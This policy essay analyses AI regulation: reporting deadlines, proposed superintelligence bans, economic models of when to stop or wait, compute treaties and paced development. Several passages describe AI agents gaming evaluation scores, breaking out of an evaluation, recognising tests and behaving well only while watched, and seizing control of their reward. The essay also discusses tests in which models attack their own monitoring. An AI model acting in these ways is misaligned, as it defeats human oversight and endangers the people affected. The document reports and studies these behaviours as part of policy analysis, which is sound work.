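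Reporting deadlines can also be too long for officials to help stop an incident. If a developer discovered a four-day intrusion at the end of the first day, a 72-hour deadline would expire just as the intrusion ended, and a 15-day deadline would expire 12 days after that. A prompt report could still warn other companies, but to stop incidents this fast, the developer has to be able to detect and shut down its own agents. A regulator can inspect the detection and shutdown controls before the agents run.

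Requiring approval for every internal experiment would halt research. A more workable rule might resemble the Asilomar levels, requiring stricter isolation and monitoring for more capable models and approval only for the riskiest work. Lawsuits are another option, but they come after the damage. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in.

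### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to prepare. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that Collingridge worried about technologies that become entrenched over decades, while AI models can change greatly within a year.

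One response is to insist on evidence first. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". They wanted lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, and Hong and colleagues measured it in a trial with 153 novices. But the results arrived months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4, and by then newer models had overtaken the ones tested.

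Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can prevent regulation. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more research while disputing existing research. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems and can choose what to study and publish. Researchers also find it easier to document familiar harms than unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Such rules need less justification than a ban because less is lost if the danger turns out to be small.

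The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani's group also asked for more transparency. SB 53 fits both positions and, unlike the 1976 chemicals law, requires companies to provide evidence before there are any signs of risk. The harder disagreement is over what to do until the evidence is conclusive. Letting developers release their models and reading the reports can work for someone who fears ordinary harms, but not for someone who fears a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, because the conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself.

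Evidence also has to be able to change a decision. In the earlier release example, waiting a year was better if the chance of danger was above about 0.2%. Suppose a developer's disclosures narrowed the estimated chance from 0.01–1% to 0.5–1%. The case for waiting would then be clear, but under SB 53 only the developer could choose to wait, and it would bear only part of the loss if it chose wrongly. Legislators could address this by deciding which findings would suspend a release and who would have to show that it was safe to resume. They would need to choose those findings before knowing which developer's model would produce them.

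## The proposed ban on superintelligence

Disclosure laws and approval bills set conditions for releasing new frontier models, but some scientists and politicians want to stop developers from building superintelligence at all. The term usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They have a serious argument that no test could prove such a system safe, but they have had more trouble defining what they want to ban.

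### A ban with an exit and a permanent one

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a bill summary, quotes this wording.

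This is strong precaution, but it allows the ban to be lifted once certain conditions are met. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that they had been met. Scientists are far from agreement. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of those who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The phrase "will be done" is also more demanding than "can be done", because scientists would have to trust the developers as well as the method.

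Drug law has no equivalent to the condition about public support, since a patient who distrusts a new medicine can decline it. Nobody could decline the risk from a superintelligence, which is a good reason to ask the public, though voters could then keep a safe technology out of use for decades.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from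 the department. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

| | 2025 statement | Sanders–Casar Act |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Banned permanently |
| Other advanced AI | Not covered | Paused, then allowed with a charter and approval |
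| Who could lift the ban | Not specified | Congress, by changing the law |
| If nobody acts | The ban continues | The ban continues, and so does the pause |

The last row matters because a future Congress could extend the Act's pause indefinitely just by refusing to pay for the department's staff. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a medicine could go on sale after 60 days if the regulator did nothing.

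The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent, unilateral and too broad. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let developers build more powerful systems if they showed "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. This keeps the burden of proof on the developer and, unlike the 2025 statement, specifies who decides whether it has been met. It also gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, because the results could earn them permission to build, which they could never get under a permanent ban.

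The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Still, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

### Would the Act ban models people already use?

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Their earlier summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* was broader, covering systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

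Even the narrower wording doesn't specify which humans the AI is compared with. A model that outperforms a typical adult on 80 of 100 tasks, but the best specialist on only 30, would be a superintelligence only by the first comparison. The result could also change with the list of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI at about the human level, so a prosecutor could at least have argued that the earlier wording covered Astra.

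The bigger problem is a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill lists six of these characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors' press release claimed that current models can automate research and hack.

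Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw today's frontier models. Under the bill, a model's ability to "greatly accelerate" research is enough on its own. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. Some models also have the hacking trait, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The criterion of automating research is less clearly met, because a defender could reply that it means automating all of it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

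So the Act would probably cover existing models under the permanent ban rather than the temporary pause. The new department would then have few frontier models left to approve, unless developers could first remove the forbidden traits under its supervision. The sponsors seem to intend to allow this. The ban on possession could also apply to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

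### Can anyone test a superintelligence safely?

Supporters of a ban argue that a superintelligence beyond human control could do permanent harm and that nobody has an accepted way to show in advance that it would stay under control. Michael Cohen, Stuart Russell and colleagues made the most careful version of this argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are AI systems designed to choose whichever plan best serves a goal over a long period. The argument has four steps:

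1. Such an agent has a reason to stop people from interfering with its goal. If its goal is to collect reward, the most reliable plan may be to seize control of whatever provides the reward.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can recognise that it is being tested, and will behave well until the test is over.
3. A test that gives the agent no real chance to escape is therefore uninformative, while a test that does give it a chance is unsafe.
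4. No other method offers enough assurance, so governments should forbid developers to build these agents and control the resources needed to do so.

The first step is convincing for an agent that plans far ahead. It is less clear that current models do, since they learn mostly from human writing and from tasks that last hours or days. But when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it found that the OpenAI agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. This is a small version of the behaviour Cohen and colleagues predicted. The agents interfered with a score during one task, which is much less than planning to keep control for years.

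*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) provides direct evidence for the second step. Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model would have picked the test about 83% of the time if shown one of each, compared with 92% for people. An agent also doesn't need to be certain it is being tested to behave well. If it would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by escaping, it should behave whenever it thinks a test is at least 50% likely.

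By the same reasoning, the agent will also pass up real opportunities to escape if the testers can make them look like tests. This fails once the agent finds evidence that nobody could fake, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at finding such evidence than people would be at disguising real opportunities.

The third step leaves out tests between the two extremes. Developers can test their safeguards instead of the agent's intentions by telling a model to attack the monitoring system and counting how often it succeeds. The result is informative even if the model has hidden aims, as long as it tries its best when told to. The test is reasonably safe if the model cannot break out of the laboratory. OpenAI's agents did break out during an evaluation, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes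 that the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. These tests can therefore support progress when each model is slightly more capable than the last, but they would be a poor way to examine a model far too capable for its safeguards.

The fourth step might one day fail, because researchers might learn to find a dangerous aim by examining a model's internal workings, without giving the model any chance to act. No such method is generally accepted yet, so the conclusion holds for now, but only for agents that could defeat both their containment and the inspection. Cohen and colleagues' ban is also narrower than the Sanders–Casar one. It would not cover a system that predicted protein shapes better than any chemist, because predicting shapes doesn't require long-term plans.

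### Growth against the risk of extinction

A ban on superintelligence might mean giving up large benefits, unlike a ban on mirror bacteria. This makes it hard to meet Gardiner's condition for using maximin, which is that people care little about the gains they give up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) mentions that he lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and expects medical breakthroughs from the systems that remain legal, though nobody knows how many cures would need a superintelligence.

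The economist Charles Jones studied this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society can use it for some number of years and then stop, keeping the higher income. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. As people get richer, that ratio rises, because another year of life becomes more valuable compared with another purchase. Society should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk:

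10% / 1% = 10

How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The ratio after T years is then 6 + 0.1T, which reaches 10 after 40 years. With higher curvature it gets there much sooner:

| Curvature of utility | Best time to use AI | Growth in income | Total risk of extinction |
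|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

It seems absurd to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for wealth, and many economists think the curvature is nearer 2 than 1. At a curvature of 2, even infinite income would justify a risk of at most 14% in this setup, because there is a limit to how much welfare money can buy. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio at which to stop would be 5, and since the ratio is already 6, society should never start.

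Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount future years by 1% a year. The value of a remaining lifetime is then proportional to 1/0.02 without AI and 1/0.015 with it. People who cared only about their own lives would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25% (1 − 0.015/0.02), however quickly extra income loses its value.

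This calculation leaves out future generations. If they count for nine times as much as people alive today, and would get the longer lives anyway once someone found a safe method, the acceptable risk falls from 25% to about 3%, and giving them even more weight would reduce it to almost zero.

### How long to wait

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models industries deciding when to adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Some industries could not switch back after a disaster. People grow more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is usually to start with little use and speed up later. If the damage would be large and in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose. Without regulation, companies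 adopt too fast because they don't bear all of the damage.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 1.2%. This is a strong argument for patience if people learn while they wait. But disaster-free years provide no evidence about a system that nobody has built, so the model supports a gradual rollout of existing AI much better than it supports a ban on superintelligence. The model also assumes that society would survive a disaster and be able to learn from it.

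Nick Bostrom's 2014 book did much to make superintelligence a public concern, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is surprisingly permissive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing. People alive now can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult, they could expect about 1,400. On that comparison alone, building it would lengthen the average life unless the chance of disaster exceeded 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

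Even so, people shouldn't necessarily build it today, because the risk may fall if they wait. How long they should wait depends partly on how quickly it falls, as a simplified calculation shows. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose a superintelligence would save nearly all of these people but has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk by two percentage points, while the deaths it fails to prevent amount to at most 0.75% of the population. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about ten years, when the risk is 7%. If research cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting would never be worthwhile.

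If future generations together count for 99 times as much as people alive today, the best delay rises from ten years to more than 50, with no change to any estimate about AI. Bostrom counts only existing people, so the paper shows that a pause would harm some of them, but it can't show that a long pause would be wrong for humanity as a whole. Bostrom's models often favour reaching the ability to build superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. Cohen and colleagues would object that this is when testing becomes most dangerous.

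All three papers also assume that someone can choose the pace for the whole world.

### Rivals, treaties and police

President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. On this view, if America stopped, China would build superintelligence a little later. Marcus and Amodei share this worry, though both want much more regulation than Trump does.

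Supporters of a ban can answer the race objection by pointing out that a country gains nothing from building a superintelligence first if nobody can control it. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think control is likely and mainly fear what a rival government would do with a superintelligence.

A partial ban could also reduce the danger. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 23%. Stopping four of them would cut it to 5%, provided the fifth did not become more reckless or hire the other four's former staff. But the fifth developer would then be the only one to gain whatever power superintelligence brings, and if that developer were a hostile government, many people would think the lower risk was not worth it.

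The sponsors also want treaties, and their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban. Their summary adds export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Congress could answer much of that objection by making the ban take effect only when China adopted an equivalent one, though each country might then wait for the other.

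There is some interest in international cooperation. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the UN to act when the bill was unveiled. The White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy under which the United States would keep its options open, partly by building technology to verify possible agreements.

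Verification would probably rely on chips, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and only a few factories can make the best ones. MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses around 40% of that. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit:

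10^24 / (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters at first. But if better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, 16 chips could do in six months what used to take them five years. The limits would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit ever smaller sites. The treaty would also do nothing about a dangerous model whose weights had already leaked, since people can run a model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

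Enforcing the ban for decades would require an intrusive authority. An official who decides which companies may build powerful AI can favour some of them, and a government that exempted its own laboratories would have a monopoly. Marcus fears that the bill's difficult benchmarks would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". Sanders, by contrast, warns that without a law a handful of technology executives would decide humanity's future. Both dangers are real, and independent inspectors and courts would help guard against them, but these checks would be hard to preserve if the government or a technology company had a superintelligence.

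### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes to slow AI development without stopping it. In September he called for three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies with employee-level access, a pace governed jointly by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared authoritarian states would get ahead. He then outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a governed pace for the frontier.

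The speed limits, the newest idea, would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. They are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without needing people. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

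A fixed wait slows fast progress a lot but has little effect on slow progress. The table gives the maximum number of new generations in a year, assuming work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations of models a year, however good the models became. Anthropic's 14-day rule would allow up to 26. The developer could keep working with its older models, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. A rule of this kind also needs to define a new model, or a company could release many small updates and claim that each was the old one.

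The effect of the waiting period depends on whether evaluators must approve the model before it ends. If they must, this would be an approval regime for internal use, which even the stricter American bills mostly lack. If the model could be used once the period expired, the rule would resemble the 60-day wait in the 1938 drug law, and a dangerous model could get through because a busy evaluator hadn't acted in time.

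Amodei has critics on both sides. When Sanders announced the bill, he compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff, who needs to "hit the brakes" rather than slow down a little. The Trump administration has resisted the oversight that Amodei wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company can gain from a rule that holds back its competitors, but this is a stronger reason to let a public body set the length of the delay than to have no delay.

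Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The case against a pause depends on that claim. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. When he makes that promise, he doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind, so the company both bears the burden of proof and decides whether it has met it.

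Some of his opponents have moved closer to him on what to regulate. Casar now proposes a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is sceptical that an explosion in AI's abilities is near, and notes that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart is still at zero. Yet he considers a closed loop of self-improvement a more important and workable target for regulation than computing thresholds or definitions of superintelligence. A regulator can check whether people still review the main decisions in a research programme, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model surpasses humanity at most tasks.

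### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI changes the world will depend on people and organisations, which adapt slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

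They therefore put more effort into reforming institutions than into restricting models, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience means that an attack or accident does less damage. Hospitals can keep offline backups of their records, software companies can repair flaws faster, and health agencies can watch sewage for new viruses. These measures work against any developer's model, including a Chinese one or an open-weight copy, so the race objection doesn't apply to them. They are also useful if the fears about AI prove wrong, because they protect against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics too.

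Resilience is much less convincing against the danger Cohen and colleagues describe. A society can recover from a cyberattack, but an agent that planned to keep control would try to remove backups and emergency plans first. Kapoor and colleagues' position therefore depends on their forecast that human limits will keep slowing AI down. If AI research speeds up faster than institutions can adapt, that forecast fails just when society most needs resilience. Hospitals and governments take years to replace their computer systems, and under Anthropic's 14-day rule a developer could build dozens of new models in that time.
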